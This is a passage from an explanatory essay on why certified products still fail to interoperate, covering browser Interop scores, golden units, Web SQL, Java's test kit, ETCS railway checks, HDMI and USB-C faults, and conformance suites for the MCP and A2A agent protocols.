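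It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement the project caused. Apple had already shipped an early version of View Transitions, which animate the change from one state of a page to another, before they became a focus area for 2025. Browser makers would have finished some of the other features without a scoreboard. The best evidence that the project made a difference comes from viewport units, which let a page size its contents to the visible area of the screen. Mozilla's *Interop 2022* (2023) reports that they went from 0% to 100% in every browser in less than a year, which it says "almost never happens".

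In 2025, much of the rise in scores came from Safari and Firefox catching up. Safari's preview version started at 43 and Firefox's only slightly higher, while Chrome and Edge started at around 80. Microsoft says that many of that year's features had first appeared in Chromium, the code that Chrome and Edge share. If the company that ships a feature first also writes most of its tests, a rising score can partly reflect other browsers matching Chrome's behaviour. But Chrome and Edge are sometimes the ones behind, as they were in February 2026 on a new colour function for which Firefox and Safari passed every test.

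Engineers who know the tests also know exactly which behaviours will earn points, and like developers of AI models, they can be tempted to work toward the score. An engineer with a month left in the year will probably fix a bug that fails a test before an equally serious one that has no test. The project is partly meant to encourage this, and it works well when the tests represent what web pages need. The anchor positioning tests didn't, so browsers could score well while developers still got different results from one to another.

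The selection also leaves out problems that nobody can yet test automatically. People who write in Japanese, for example, often use an input method editor, a program that turns keystrokes into characters the keyboard doesn't have. Mozilla found in 2022 that browsers handled this input differently, but there was no system for writing automated tests of it that worked across browsers. The project treats these problems as "investigations", which try to improve the tests or the specification first. At the end of 2025, Mozilla's picture of the dashboard showed a score of 36 for the investigations and 95 for the focus areas. In 2026 the group is still working out how to test accessibility and some behaviour on mobile phones.

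### Public comparison as an incentive

Interop issues no certificate, and no contract or law requires browser makers to act on its scores. They do the work anyway, partly because the results are public. Apple pointed out that Safari's score rose more than any other browser's in 2025, and said it had argued for focus areas that it knew would require a lot of work on its own engine. Choosing hard targets gave Safari a low score in January but let it show a large improvement by December. Mozilla was proud to have raised Firefox's score from 46 to 99.

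The scores can also embarrass a company. In February 2026, Bytes reported that Firefox alone was holding back a feature called container style queries, passing 4.7% of the tests while other browsers passed 80–90%. Mozilla could hardly dismiss the comparison as a rival's marketing, because it had helped choose the features and agreed to use those tests. This is an advantage of a jointly chosen target over an outsider's ranking.

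But shame is a weak incentive for a company that has little to lose from it, and it works only on features that no participant has vetoed. Web developers strengthen the incentive because they would rather write a page once than work around each browser's quirks. They can also check the scores fairly easily by opening their own pages in several browsers.

Apple uses the tests as something closer to a certification requirement. Its *Using alternative browser engines in the European Union* says that an iPhone browser with an alternative engine there must pass 90% of Web Platform Tests and 80% of Test262, a JavaScript test suite. Apple measures the 90% against the largest number of individual checks that any browser on the public results page has run, so a feature with ten thousand checks counts a thousand times as much as one with ten, regardless of their importance to users. Apple shares control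 of the tests with others, but it sets the pass mark for browsers that will compete with Safari.

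## Reference implementations and golden units

When a standard leaves a question open, an engineer can often answer it quickly by trying a working product. A reference implementation is published to show how a standard can be built. A golden unit is a trusted device that other products are tested against, like the equipment in a Wi-Fi test bed. One product can be both. MoCA, an industry alliance for home networking over coaxial cable, defines its "Golden Node" as a reference implementation it has approved, according to Law Insider's *Golden Node definition*.

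Atmel, Freescale, Silicon Labs and Texas Instruments supplied the golden units for the 2012 version of ZigBee, a low-power radio standard for devices such as smart meters and thermostats. According to Friedrich, in *Golden Units Are Certified For ZigBee 2012*, testers would test every later ZigBee platform against these units for both conformance and interoperability. This gave the units part of the specification's role in defining conformance.

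### How a device replaces the document

Suppose a standard for heating systems requires every temperature report to state whether it is in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and requires controllers to reject reports that don't. The golden unit is a controller with a small bug that makes it treat those reports as Celsius instead of rejecting them. A company tests a thermostat that never states the scale. The heating comes on at the right moment, so the thermostat passes, and the company sells a million of them.

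A second company builds a controller that rejects these reports, as the standard requires, so it doesn't work with any of the million thermostats. The company could explain the standard to every customer who calls, but its engineers will probably add a line of code that assumes Celsius instead. After that, any controller built from the standard alone will fail in a lot of homes.

A third company, which sells mostly in the United States, adds a similar line but assumes Fahrenheit. When the thermostat reports 20 in a comfortable room, this controller treats the value as 20°F (about −7°C) and runs the heating continuously.

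Vendors also design for the golden unit's behavior where the standard doesn't specify one. If the standard doesn't say how often a controller should request a reading, and the golden unit requests one every minute, thermostat makers will choose batteries for that rate. A controller that requests a reading every second will then drain the batteries quickly while still complying with the standard.

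The golden unit's maker can fix the bug, and new thermostats with the same fault will then fail their tests. But the old ones are still in people's homes, so controllers still need the extra line. Under ETSI's guide, the corrected golden unit also loses its qualified status until it passes the tests again.

Even so, a working reference is useful because it gives everyone who checks it the same definite answer where the prose is vague. But that consistency makes ambiguities harder to find. Two independent teams may discover an unclear sentence because they read it differently, but they will almost never disagree if both check the golden unit. The arrangement also favours the unit's owner, whose other products probably behave in similar ways.

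Using several golden units from different makers reduces these problems. If ZigBee's four chip makers had written their software independently, a bug like the controller's would probably have appeared in only one maker's unit, and the thermostat would have failed with the other three.

### Tolerating other products' errors

The second company's extra line of code follows the robustness principle, old advice to Internet programmers to be strict about what their programs send and tolerant of what they receive. Postel put an early version in his specification of the Internet Protocol in January 1980, three months before the bake-off with the boxing divisions. He reasoned that people might interpret the specification differently.

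*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), which the Internet Architecture Board published as RFC 9413, keeps part of this advice. Software should still survive other products' bugs and deliberate attacks, but the paper argues that accepting messages the specification doesn't provide for is not always good practice. Once enough products accept a faulty message, senders have little reason to stop sending it, and every later product has to accept it too. Engineers call these later products "bug-for-bug compatible".

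Their example comes from TLS, which encrypts web connections. A client's opening message can list extensions in any order. Some widely used servers closed the connection if the last extension was empty, so client developers had to put a non-empty one last. Other companies had to work around these overly strict servers, as they did the overly lenient golden unit, because both were so common.

Thomson and Schinazi think a market tends to settle into one of two states. If most products reject errors, a new product with a bug fails immediately and its maker fixes it, but if most tolerate errors, the bug survives. Either way, the products already in use become what they call a "de facto conformance test suite", which can override the written standard. Only a few companies have the resources to test against everything on the Internet, so newcomers discover many of its quirks only by running into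 them.

They recommend continuing to maintain the standard and the products together. An engineer who finds a faulty message should tell the company that sent it, and report the gap if the specification doesn't explain how to handle the error. Sometimes the committee adopts what products already do. The standard for BGP, the protocol for routing between networks, required routers to reset the whole connection after a malformed update, but many routers responded less drastically. A later RFC documented that practice and gave exact rules.

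This works only if companies can update their products, and many thermostats never get an update. Strictness also has to be common, because if only one controller rejects the faulty reports, customers will buy a different one. The Board approved the document broadly but not unanimously, because some people in the IETF doubted that the advice applied everywhere. The advice seems most clearly right for golden units, which are usually among the earliest products. Thomson and Schinazi argue that developers of early products have a stronger obligation to follow the text because later developers will copy their work.

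### Web SQL

Web SQL was a proposal to give web pages a database inside the browser that they could query in SQL, the usual language for databases. SQL has many dialects, so the standard had to choose one. *Web SQL Database* (Hickson, 2010) states that browsers "must implement the SQL dialect supported by Sqlite 3.6.19", a release of the free database program SQLite. The document's reference entry for SQL reads, "The precise dialect has not yet been specified."

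The W3C stopped work on the proposal in November 2010 because its rules required several independent implementations and every interested company had used SQLite. Agreement between their browsers was therefore no evidence that the text of the specification was adequate.

Maynard (2011) complained on a W3C mailing list that the work had died because SQLite was "too good". Aryeh Gregor argued more carefully that independent implementations were a means to practical ends, such as competition and freedom from lock-in. SQLite already served many of those ends because it was in the public domain and ran on every major operating system. Browsers that all used it would also agree with each other far more often than browsers with separately written databases. But Gregor accepted that relying on a single implementation would stifle innovation in the long run.

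Sicking (2011), a browser developer, replied that SQLite's makers don't promise to keep the dialect the same between releases. A company that uses SQLite in its own software can test a new release before upgrading, but a web developer can't, because users upgrade their browsers whenever they like. Browser makers couldn't stay on an old release either, because they needed the security fixes. Sicking also didn't want to be committed to SQLite forever, and some companies refused to include it for legal reasons.

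A full written description of the dialect might have helped. In a comment under Mozilla's *Beyond HTML5* (2010), Arun Ranganathan said that "do what SQLite does" wasn't a good standard, and that browser makers would first have had to standardise a subset of SQL. Hickson (2011) says he offered several times to write the description, but nobody wanted to build a second implementation from it.

Sicking's first objection proved correct. According to Chrome for Developers' *Deprecating and removing Web SQL*, Chrome's engineers had to keep updating SQLite for security, but the standard required them to match version 3.6.19 exactly. Firefox never supported Web SQL, Safari's engine dropped it in 2019, and Chrome dropped it in version 119. Chrome's team now suggests that websites ship their own database as a package, which would let each developer decide when to upgrade.

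### Java and Apache Harmony

Browser makers could at least use SQLite without anyone's permission, but one company controlled the tests for Java, a programming language and the platform that runs its programs.

The Java Community Process, which produces Java's specifications, requires the company that leads a specification to provide a reference implementation and a test suite, called a technology compatibility kit. Sun Microsystems led the work on Java SE, the edition for ordinary computers. According to an FAQ from the Apache Software Foundation, a charity that supports open-source software, the maker of a product that passed the kit could call the product compatible and received rights to the patents that any implementation would need.

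In 2005 the foundation began work on Harmony, a free version of Java SE that didn't use Sun's code. From August 2006 the foundation tried to get the kit. Sun was willing to provide it for free but wanted to limit how people used the tested software. Under Sun's terms, for example, they could run the software on a desktop computer, but not on the same computer inside a shopping-mall kiosk or an airport X-ray machine.

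Writing for the foundation, Magnusson (2007) argued in *Open Letter to Sun Microsystems* that these limits protected Sun's commercial Java business and broke the rules of the Java Community Process. No open-source licence allows such limits, so accepting them would have defeated the purpose of Harmony.

That August, InfoQ (2007) reported that a new licence made the kit easier to obtain for projects "substantially derived" from OpenJDK, the open-source version of Sun's own implementation. Harmony didn't qualify because its code was independent. The licence therefore favoured shared code, whereas the IETF's rule requires different code bases, which are more likely to expose ambiguities in a specification.

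Sun also had a reasonable case. Programmers want a Java program to run the same way everywhere, which a strict test helps to ensure, and somebody has to pay for the test. The foundation didn't object to Sun charging companies for the kit. Oracle (2018), which had bought Sun and kept the policy, points out that many companies have commercial agreements to test independent implementations. The terms therefore allowed independent code, but excluded an open-source project that could not accept limits on its users.

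In December 2010 the Java Community Process's executive committee approved work on the next versions of Java by a large majority. Apache voted against it and then resigned from the committee. In its response, reproduced in Henrik on Java's *Oracle Response to Apache Departure from JCP* (2010), Oracle described Apache's vote as "effectively voting against moving Java forward". Apache Software Foundation's *The ASF Resigns From the JCP Executive Committee* says that most committee members, including Oracle, had publicly opposed restrictions of this kind, but they still approved the new version.

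Apache retired Harmony in November 2011, and the licence was only one of the reasons. According to InfoQ's *Apache Harmony Finale* (2011), IBM, the main corporate sponsor, had moved its development work to OpenJDK, and Harmony had fallen behind on speed. But IBM might have stayed if there had been a realistic chance of Harmony being allowed to use the Java name. Sun never had to stop anyone from writing a competing product, because without the test kit Harmony could not claim to be compatible and its users could not be sure of their patent rights, which would put off most businesses.

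Oracle's *Stand-Alone TCK License Agreement*, a more recent form of the licence, costs companies $100,000 a year and is free for qualifying non-profits. It still excludes kiosks, mobile phones and printers. Licensees may not market a product as a substitute for a stand-alone version of Java, which is what Harmony was meant to be. They also may not describe a product as "90% compatible", whereas browser makers publish such percentages every day. They agree not to develop other test suites for the same specification, although a second suite would be a good way to find mistakes in Oracle's. Developers who start from OpenJDK's code can apply to use the kit for free, according to OpenJDK's *Gaining Access to the JCK*.

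### A dominant model as the golden unit

AI agents could acquire a golden unit without anyone choosing one. Suppose one developer's model runs 60% of the sales agents used by wholesalers, and a restaurant's purchasing agent completes 80% of its orders, whichever sales agent it deals with. The purchasing agent's developer finds a change that raises the figure to 90% with the dominant model but lowers it to 70% with the others. The average rises to 82% (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70), so the developer makes the change. If competitors do the same, less common sales agents will lose orders until their makers adapt them to imitate the dominant model.

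A programming interface can spread in a similar way. A small company might copy the request format of a larger rival's model so that customers can switch without rewriting their software. But that software might also depend on undocumented behavior, such as the rival's model always giving the date before the price, and the small company would have to copy that too. The rival could change its interface at any time, and the small company would have to follow.

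The benchmarks described earlier give only indirect evidence that agents adapt to a dominant partner. In *The Collaboration Gap*, o3 picked up a weaker partner's habits within one conversation, but that doesn't show that developers are tuning their agents to the most popular model. A tester could check for such tuning by pairing many developers' purchasing agents with the dominant sales agent and with less common ones of similar ability. If most of the purchasing agents did better with the dominant one, tuning would be a likely explanation.

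The risk is greatest when the dominant model's developer replaces it. Suppose a purchasing agent tuned with the old model learned not to send a confirmation after "Thursday works", but the new model requires one. If the agent completes only 70% of its orders with the new model, as it does with the others, its average falls from 82% to 70%. Without the tuning, its average might have stayed at 80%.

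Like the web developers Sicking described, the restaurant can't control when the wholesaler's agent changes. Testers could keep a copy of the old model as a fixed partner, which would make their results easier to compare from year to year. But if wholesalers have moved to the new model, passing a test with the old one is weak evidence that next week's deliveries will go smoothly. Freezing the model for everyone would repeat the problem with SQLite 3.6.19, because the model's developer will sometimes need to fix a security flaw.

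Thomson and Schinazi's advice suggests a more modest safeguard. A purchasing agent could ask "Is that a confirmed booking?" instead of guessing. Its developer would then find the ambiguity in the conversation logs, rather than learn of it from a restaurant whose flour never arrived. The extra message is a small burden on a single order, but a developer whose agent always asks may still lose customers to one whose agent guesses, at least until the dominant model changes.

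## Incompatibilities that survive certification

Europe's railways have an official record of certified products failing together. In the European Train Control System (ETCS), trackside equipment sends messages to an on-board computer that supervises the train's speed. Assessors called notified bodies certify the trackside and on-board equipment separately. In its rules for this equipment, the European Commission accepts that "even a successful certification process cannot always exclude" repeated failures when the two are used together.

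### Approved trains on approved tracks

The Commission gives four possible reasons for such incompatibilities: faults in the specifications, different interpretations of them, design errors and incorrect installation. In *ETCS & Radio System Compatibility (ESC/RSC)*, the European Union Agency for Railways also lists differences in national signalling equipment and in engineering and operating rules.

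In 2019, EU rules formalised a further check. The company that manages a rail network sorts its track into "types" and defines compatibility checks for each. The train's equipment goes through these checks in a laboratory or on the track, and a notified body confirms that the results are complete and meet the pass criteria. A train must pass for at least one type in every network where it will run. It can add other types later without a new authorisation if it needs no modification.

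Many networks had demanded compatibility tests before the rule required them, so it mostly formalised an existing practice, according to *On the implementation of ETCS system compatibility (ESC) and radio system compatibility* (Domingo Ortuño, Klecha and Hernández Fernández, 2020), a report to the Commission on the agency's behalf. By May 2020, 16 of the 21 countries with ETCS had submitted something, but the agency had validated only Sweden's checks. The submissions contained 74 compatibility types from 14 countries, including 23 from the Netherlands. Most network managers had based their types on particular lines and ETCS levels, and some also on the supplier of the trackside equipment. A train that works on one line may therefore need more checks before it can run on another.

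Some managers would not publish their checks because the trackside supplier claimed to own them. The agency disagreed, since a train's maker can't prepare for a test it isn't allowed to see. Other managers used the checks to press for train features that the EU specification leaves optional. The agency responded that tests of optional features may stay on the list, but every train passes them, whether or not it has the features.

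Domingo Ortuño and colleagues give no failure rates. The closest they come is saying that some of Belgium's checks follow "bad experience in the past". So the report is good evidence that railways thought the risk justified a lot of extra testing, but it doesn't show how often certified equipment failed.

The trains' radios needed far fewer of these checks. Of the 13 network managers that had sent information about radio checks, five required none for voice and eight required none for data. The five considered the certificates sufficient for voice, while some of the eight relied on the ETCS checks to test the radio as well. Radios probably need fewer checks because a radio call depends less on how engineers laid out a particular line.

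Testing every train on every line is expensive. One of two ways to reduce the cost is to test in a laboratory, as Denmark does. Banedanmark's *ETCS system compatibility process* (2022) assigns its checks to a joint test laboratory in Copenhagen. According to Domingo Ortuño and colleagues, most checks are exchanges of messages that a laboratory can reproduce fully if it has the same control equipment and exact track data. A few need a real train, such as measuring how long the radio goes silent when a train at top speed passes between radio cells.

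The other way is to repeat only the tests that depend on the trackside equipment. Infrabel, which manages Belgium's network, marks some tests to be run on every type of trackside equipment and others on just one. Suppose there are 40 tests and four types. Running every test on every type takes 160 runs. If only ten tests depend on the type, 70 runs are enough (10 × 4 + 30).

The European Union Agency for Railways calls the checks a temporary measure, and the European Commission's 2023 rules are meant to phase them out. Domingo Ortuño and colleagues had suggested a sensible first step: moving any check that doesn't depend on a particular line into the general tests for on-board equipment. Progress seems slow, however. The agency's list of types, the *ESC/RSC Technical Document*, has reached version 36 and cites the 2023 rules as its basis.

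### A receiver and a games console

In October 2020, reports appeared that some new home-cinema receivers showed a black screen with certain sources. A receiver plays the sound from a source, such as a games console, and passes the picture to the television. The affected models came from Denon, Marantz and Yamaha and used the same Panasonic chip for HDMI 2.1, then the latest version of the standard for video cables. According to Audioholics' *Bug in HDMI 2.1 chips Affect AV Receivers, XBOX Series X* (2020), the problem occurred with Microsoft's Xbox Series X and Nvidia's newest graphics cards at high settings, such as 4K video at 120 frames a second.

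The list of failing pairs later shrank. StereoNET's *Latest Denon and Marantz AV Receivers HDMI 2.1 Bug Fixed* concluded that only Xbox owners were affected. Sony's PlayStation 5 worked with the same receivers. A German report, translated in the forum thread *HDMI 2.1 chip used in many AVRs probably buggy*, gives a plausible reason. Both consoles used a new transmission method called Fixed Rate Link, but they sent the video data in different patterns, and the chip mishandled the Xbox's pattern.

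The receivers had probably passed the official tests. The HDMI Licensing Administrator's *HDMI 2.1b Specification Technology Overview* says a maker may not advertise the standard's features until the product has passed compliance testing. If the same rule applied to the 2020 version, receivers sold with those features had passed unless their makers broke the rule. Sound United, which owned Denon and Marantz, didn't mention test results in its statement about the fault. It blamed an "HDMI chipset mismatch" without saying whose chip was wrong.

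The tests probably missed it for two reasons. First, nobody had to connect the products to each other. *HDMI® Testing Services for Compliance & Logo Certification*, a service description from the test centre Granite River Labs, lists interoperability testing as "not required for certification". Second, the tests for the new transmission method may have been incomplete. Allion Labs, another test company, describes an update with 47 new test methods for displays, mostly related to Fixed Rate Link. The announcement is undated, so the update may have come before or after the receivers' tests.

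Even an interoperability test could have missed the fault if it paired the receivers with the wrong device. A laboratory that had only a PlayStation 5 would have seen a perfect picture. The receivers and the Xbox were both new that year, so the obvious chance to find the problem was to test the prototypes together before either company ordered chips in bulk.

Fixing the receivers already in people's homes was slow. Sound United first advised owners to connect the console directly to the television or to run it at 60 frames a second. In April 2021 it announced an external adapter, the SPK618, to correct the signal between the Xbox and the receiver (StereoNET, *Sound United Solves Denon and Marantz AVR HDMI Problem*, 2021). Owners could order it from 15 May, almost seven months after the first reports, and it was free to those who could prove they had an affected model. New receivers with a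 corrected chip followed. Yamaha also recommended a direct connection to the television and promised updates, according to Engadget's *Denon, Marantz and Yamaha address 4K, 8K and 120Hz gaming issues*.

### Laptops that could not see newer networks

The receiver and the console were both new, but an older product can also stop working when the devices it connects to change. Intel warns that some of its Wi-Fi adapters for 802.11ac, the generation before Wi-Fi 6, may not list Wi-Fi 6 networks as available if the driver, the software that runs the adapter, is old. The laptop then can't connect to the new router, even at the older, slower speed.

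Intel's notice doesn't give the adapters' certification status, but a certified adapter could have this fault. The Wi-Fi Alliance began certifying 802.11ac products in 2013, and a laboratory can only test an adapter with routers that exist at the time. If the certificate lasts for the life of the product, it will eventually cover adapters used with routers designed after the test.

According to ASUS's *How to fix laptop wireless card driver can't find router's wireless SSID*, driver version 20.70.0 or later, which is a free download, solves the problem. But owners have to know they need it, and a customer whose laptop sees every network except the new one will naturally suspect the router. TP-Link, which makes routers, was still updating its instructions for these customers in April 2026, and they now cover Wi-Fi 7. TP-Link's *Cannot detect or find the wireless signal of Wi-Fi6/Wi-Fi6E/Wi-Fi7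 products* adds that three of the older adapter families are no longer supported and their drivers are no longer available.

A router maker could have found this fault before launch by testing with old laptops, but only if it hadn't updated their software. Engineers tend to keep their test equipment up to date, but many customers don't. A test bed for new routers should therefore include some devices with drivers that are several years old.

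### A computer that broke the standard

Owners of the Raspberry Pi 4, a small and inexpensive computer, saw a similar problem. The computer worked with some USB-C chargers and cables but got no power from others. In this case, however, the product didn't conform to the standard.

A USB-C socket has two pins, CC1 and CC2, that let a charger work out what it is connected to. TechSpot's *Design flaw prevents the Raspberry Pi 4 from working with all USB-C* explains that each pin should have its own resistor. The Pi's designers instead connected both pins to a single resistor. Basic cables still worked, but many laptop cables contain a chip that identifies the cable. When one of these connected the Pi to a charger that followed the standard, the charger supplied 0 volts instead of 5. *How to design a proper USB-C™ power sink* calls the mistake very common, and its writer had seen it dozens of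 times in prototypes and in products on sale.

PC Gamer's *Raspberry Pi admits it screwed up the USB-C port* reported that Eben Upton, Raspberry Pi's co-founder, was surprised that the company's "quite extensive" field testing had missed the fault in the Pi 4's port. Perhaps most of the testers used basic cables. More field testing might have helped, but a conformance test that measured the resistance at each pin would have too, without needing a collection of chargers. Because Upton was talking about the company's own tests rather than certification, the Pi 4 is little evidence of how often certified products fail, although customers can't easily distinguish a fault that a company's tests missed from one that certification missed.

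Owners could avoid the problem with a basic cable or Raspberry Pi's own $8 power supply. In June 2021, Raspberry Pi (2021) gave the fault as its reason for changing to a new circuit board revision.

### One laboratory for several platforms

Makers of smart-home devices face a problem similar to the railways'. The platforms award their own badges, such as "Works with Google Home", even for devices that follow the Matter standard. Earning these badges often required completely separate tests, according to CE Pro's *Apple Partners with CSA On Matter “Works With” Program* (2025). Apparently the platforms didn't consider a Matter certificate enough evidence that a device would work well with their products.

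The Connectivity Standards Alliance, which is responsible for Matter, now runs an interoperability lab in Portland, Oregon, whose results can replace the separate tests. *Driving Innovation with the Alliance Interop Lab and Two New Certification Programs* announced that Apple had begun to accept the lab's results and that Google and Samsung would do so later in 2025. Amazon has since joined, according to The Verge Today's *Amazon joins matter works with certification program*, so a company that wants all four badges can send its device to one place.

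The change has been gradual. Under Google's *CSA Interop Test Lab integration transition*, Google would have accepted only the laboratory's results from the beginning of 2026. Google's *Alliance Interop Test Lab integration transition*, apparently a later version of the same notice, encourages manufacturers to use the laboratory and describes a phase with two possible routes.

The laboratory makes it cheaper to test a device with each platform, so more devices should get tested, but it can't reproduce every home. IKEA announced its troubled Matter devices about ten months after Apple began accepting the laboratory's results, though IKEA may not have used the laboratory. A home can also contain equipment from several platforms, and a device that works with each of four platforms separately could still fail in a home that combines two of them, for which there are six possible pairs.

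### Five causes of the remaining failures

Failures that remain after certification can be sorted by cause, which also suggests how to look for them.

| Cause | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Untested pair | Receivers with the Panasonic chip and the Xbox Series X | Connect prototypes before release |
| Optional features | An HDMI source that sends only uncompressed video and a display that accepts only compressed video | Compare the two makers' lists of features |
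| Later changes | Old Intel drivers and Wi-Fi 6 routers | Test new products with old ones that nobody has updated |
| Load and operating conditions | A train that changes radio cells at top speed | Test at the limits, on the real network if necessary |
| Faults in the standard | ETCS specifications that suppliers interpret differently | Compare independent implementations and correct the text |

Manufacturers of HDMI devices may support compressed video, uncompressed video or both, and the HDMI Licensing Administrator has a label for each option. For 4K video at 120 frames a second, "4K120A" means uncompressed, "4K120B" means compressed and "4K120AB" means both. Hypothetically, a customer who reads only "4K120" on two boxes could buy devices that share no mode at that resolution and frame rate.

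Load has the least evidence of the causes discussed here. Advanced ETCS laboratories test for it on the railways by simulating several trains under one control centre, but none of the consumer failures above came from too many devices or too much traffic. Such failures may be rare. They may also be harder to investigate, because an overloaded network often recovers before an engineer can look at it, while a receiver with the wrong chip shows a black screen every time.

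A failure can also have more than one cause. *Panasonic HDMI 2.1 boo-boo*, a reader's forum summary of the original German magazine article, attributes the HDMI 2.1 failure to both a bug in the chip and a weak point in the HDMI specification. A forum post is weak evidence of a problem in the specification, but the combination would be unsurprising, because an engineer is more likely to make a mistake where the text is unclear, and the test writer is more likely to overlook it.

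None of the companies involved gave a failure rate in these accounts. The Wi-Fi Alliance's figure, that half of all products need a second round of tests, covers problems that laboratories caught before certification. To measure what the laboratories miss, someone would have to buy certified products at random and connect them in pairs. The sample would have to be large, because if 3% of pairs failed, a tester who tried 100 random pairs would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no failure (0.97¹⁰⁰). The tester would also have to account for sales, because a fault in one pair of products can affect many homes if one of them is as popular as the Xbox.

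## Test suites for AI agent protocols

Two standards for AI agents, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A), already have public test suites. Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects.

MCP standardises how an agent uses tools and data. The agent contains a client, which connects to a server that offers tools. If a restaurant's stock database has an MCP server, the restaurant's purchasing agent can list the server's tools and call the one that reports how much flour is left. The protocol also covers how the client gets permission to do this. Any agent with an MCP client can use the same server, so the restaurant doesn't have to build a new integration for each agent.

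A2A standardises how one agent gives work to another. The developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four objects: agent cards, messages, tasks and artifacts. An agent card is a file at a fixed web address that lists an agent's skills, where to send requests and how to log in. A message from another agent can start a task, which moves through defined states such as "working", "input required" and "completed". An artifact is whatever the task produces, such as a document. The agent that asked for the work sees only these objects, not the other agent's model or tools. A wholesaler's sales agent could take an order over A2A and then use MCP to check the warehouse.

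### How MCP tests software kits

Most developers use a software development kit (SDK), a library for their programming language that writes a protocol's messages for them. One mistake in an SDK can end up in thousands of products, so MCP's conformance tests concentrate on SDKs.

Each test scenario covers one interaction, such as a client logging in, and contains several checks. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's instructions, the suite tests a client by starting its own server, running the client with that server's address, recording the messages and checking them against the specification. It tests a server by acting as the client. In the talk *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses*, Carleton, a core maintainer of MCP, mentions scenarios that simulate attacks.

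The suite found a fault in how the Java SDK's client handles dropped connections, according to *Validation Results*, a file in the project's repository. The client passed all 16 checks in a scenario where a server demands wider permissions than the client has. But when a server told it how long to wait before reconnecting after a dropped connection, it reconnected immediately and didn't report the last event it had received. If many clients ignored the wait time, they could keep an overloaded server from recovering.

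*SDKs Tiering System* (Harper and Weinberger, 2025) proposes that, to test servers, the maintainers of each SDK build an example server with the same set of tools. One tool returns a line of text, another returns an image, and a third logs three events in order. The suite calls each tool and checks the reply. A pass shows that a developer can build a correct server with the SDK, but a company can still use it to write a server that breaks the protocol. Companies can run the suite on their own servers, but nobody requires them to.

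The same proposal sorts SDKs into three tiers. The Model Context Protocol project's current rules set out how an SDK can lose its place.

| Tier | Tests the SDK must pass | Possible reason for relegation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Any test fails continuously for four weeks |
| 2 | 80% | More than 20% of tests fail continuously for four weeks |
| 3 | No minimum | None |

A working group decides case by case whether to relegate an SDK, and records its reasons. It can also relegate an SDK whose maintainers leave issues unaddressed for two months. The percentages count only tests for the MCP version that the SDK targets, and exclude experimental features and tests that are pending or disputed.

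An 80% pass rate can leave two tier 2 SDKs with only 60% of the features in common if each lacks a different fifth, as with the browsers' shared score. Harper and Weinberger also suggested badges such as "90% MCP Compliant", which is almost the phrase that Oracle forbids in its licence for Java's test kit. Buyers would learn more from a badge that named the missing features.

### No final change without a test

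A suite goes out of date when the specification changes and the tests don't. An SDK could then pass every test while lacking major new features. The Model Context Protocol project addressed this in 2026 with a rule called SEP-2484. (SEP stands for Specification Enhancement Proposal, the document in which someone proposes a change to MCP.)

The rule applies to any change in behaviour that another product could observe, such as a change in the messages, an error code or the way a connection closes. The project's maintainers can accept such a change without a test. But it can't become final until the official suite has a test scenario for it, the proposal's reference implementation passes that scenario, and a "traceability file" maps each requirement to a check or gives a reason for leaving it out.

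Suppose a proposal says that a server must return a particular error code when a file is missing and should include the file's name, and that the client must warn the user on screen and may try again. The error code and the file's name each get a check, but omitting the name counts only as a warning. The on-screen warning gets a row explaining that it is excluded because it doesn't appear in the messages. Trying again needs no row because it is optional.

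The file makes gaps easy to see. If it excludes eight of a proposal's ten absolute requirements from testing, either those eight are hard to test or the test's author stopped early. The proposal's sponsor, the maintainer who guides it through review, should find out which. But the sponsor also decides what counts as a requirement, so a careless sponsor could approve a file that accounts for every requirement on the list even though the list is incomplete.

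MCP already required a reference implementation. SEP-2484 argues that this wasn't enough because a reference implementation shows only that a feature can be built and one valid way to build it. A Rust programmer can learn very little from a TypeScript reference about whether her own code is correct. A test gives her a definite answer, and if she thinks that answer is wrong, the disagreement may reveal an ambiguity in the specification.

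This is a good argument, but a test suite can also turn into a golden unit if developers treat whatever it accepts as correct. SEP-2484 guards against that by ranking the specification above the tests, so any disagreement between them counts as a bug in the test.

A developer who thinks a test contradicts the text opens an issue and cites the passage. If a maintainer of the suite labels the test "disputed", it stops counting towards any SDK's tier until the dispute is settled. That might mean correcting the test, clarifying the text or rejecting the complaint with reasons. If the two sides can't agree on what the text means, either can ask MCP's core maintainers for a ruling. This procedure is more open than the veto in the browser makers' Interop project.

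A remaining weakness is that the same person may write a proposal, its test and its reference implementation. SEP-2484 notes that the proposal's author is often the best person to write the test, because writing it exposes vague wording while it is still easy to fix. But an author who also wrote the reference implementation could miss an unclear sentence that the IETF's rule of two independent implementations might have exposed. The first independent reader may then be an SDK maintainer whose SDK fails the test after the change is final.

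### The specification of July 2026

The next version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, was a hard first test of this arrangement. Its main change made the protocol stateless, so a server no longer has to keep a session open for each client. The Model Context Protocol project lists the two central proposals, SEP-2575 and SEP-2567, as final, along with SEP-2484 itself.

The stateless design may have been subject to the new rule, but the list doesn't show whether it was. SEP-2484 exempts any change that was final before the rule took effect, and the list gives the date each proposal began, not the date it became final.

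The suite seems to have kept up with the specification. Plain, a web framework with its own MCP server, runs the official tests with the July version selected. It also keeps a list of checks it doesn't yet pass, to separate new faults from known ones. The *Conformance Coverage* report for mcpkit, an unofficial SDK, uses the traceability data to show which proposals its tests cover. An independent test tool, *mcp protocol conformance*, was slower. Its description, written shortly before the release, says that tests for the stateless version would come later.

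None of this shows how many checks the official SDKs passed on release day, which would be the best measure of how the July version fared. Plain's list of expected failures shows that a specification can have a complete set of tests before its implementers finish their work.

### A2A's two test kits

A2A has one kit for conformance testing and another for interoperability testing. A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)* describes the conformance kit, which shares its name with Java's test kit but is in a public repository. The kit separates mandatory requirements from optional ones and selects tests based on the agent's card. The card therefore serves the same purpose as the PICS, the questionnaire that vendors of telecommunications equipment fill in. For example, the kit doesn't need to test streaming if the card doesn't list streaming of results as one of the agent's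 capabilities.

The second kit checks whether different SDKs work together. A2A Project's *ITK* (2026) describes a test program that sends the first agent an instruction containing another for the second agent, which in turn contains one for the third. Each agent reads the next agent's card, works out how to contact it and passes on the rest of the instruction. The replies then travel back along the chain, and the test program checks the record of the exchange.

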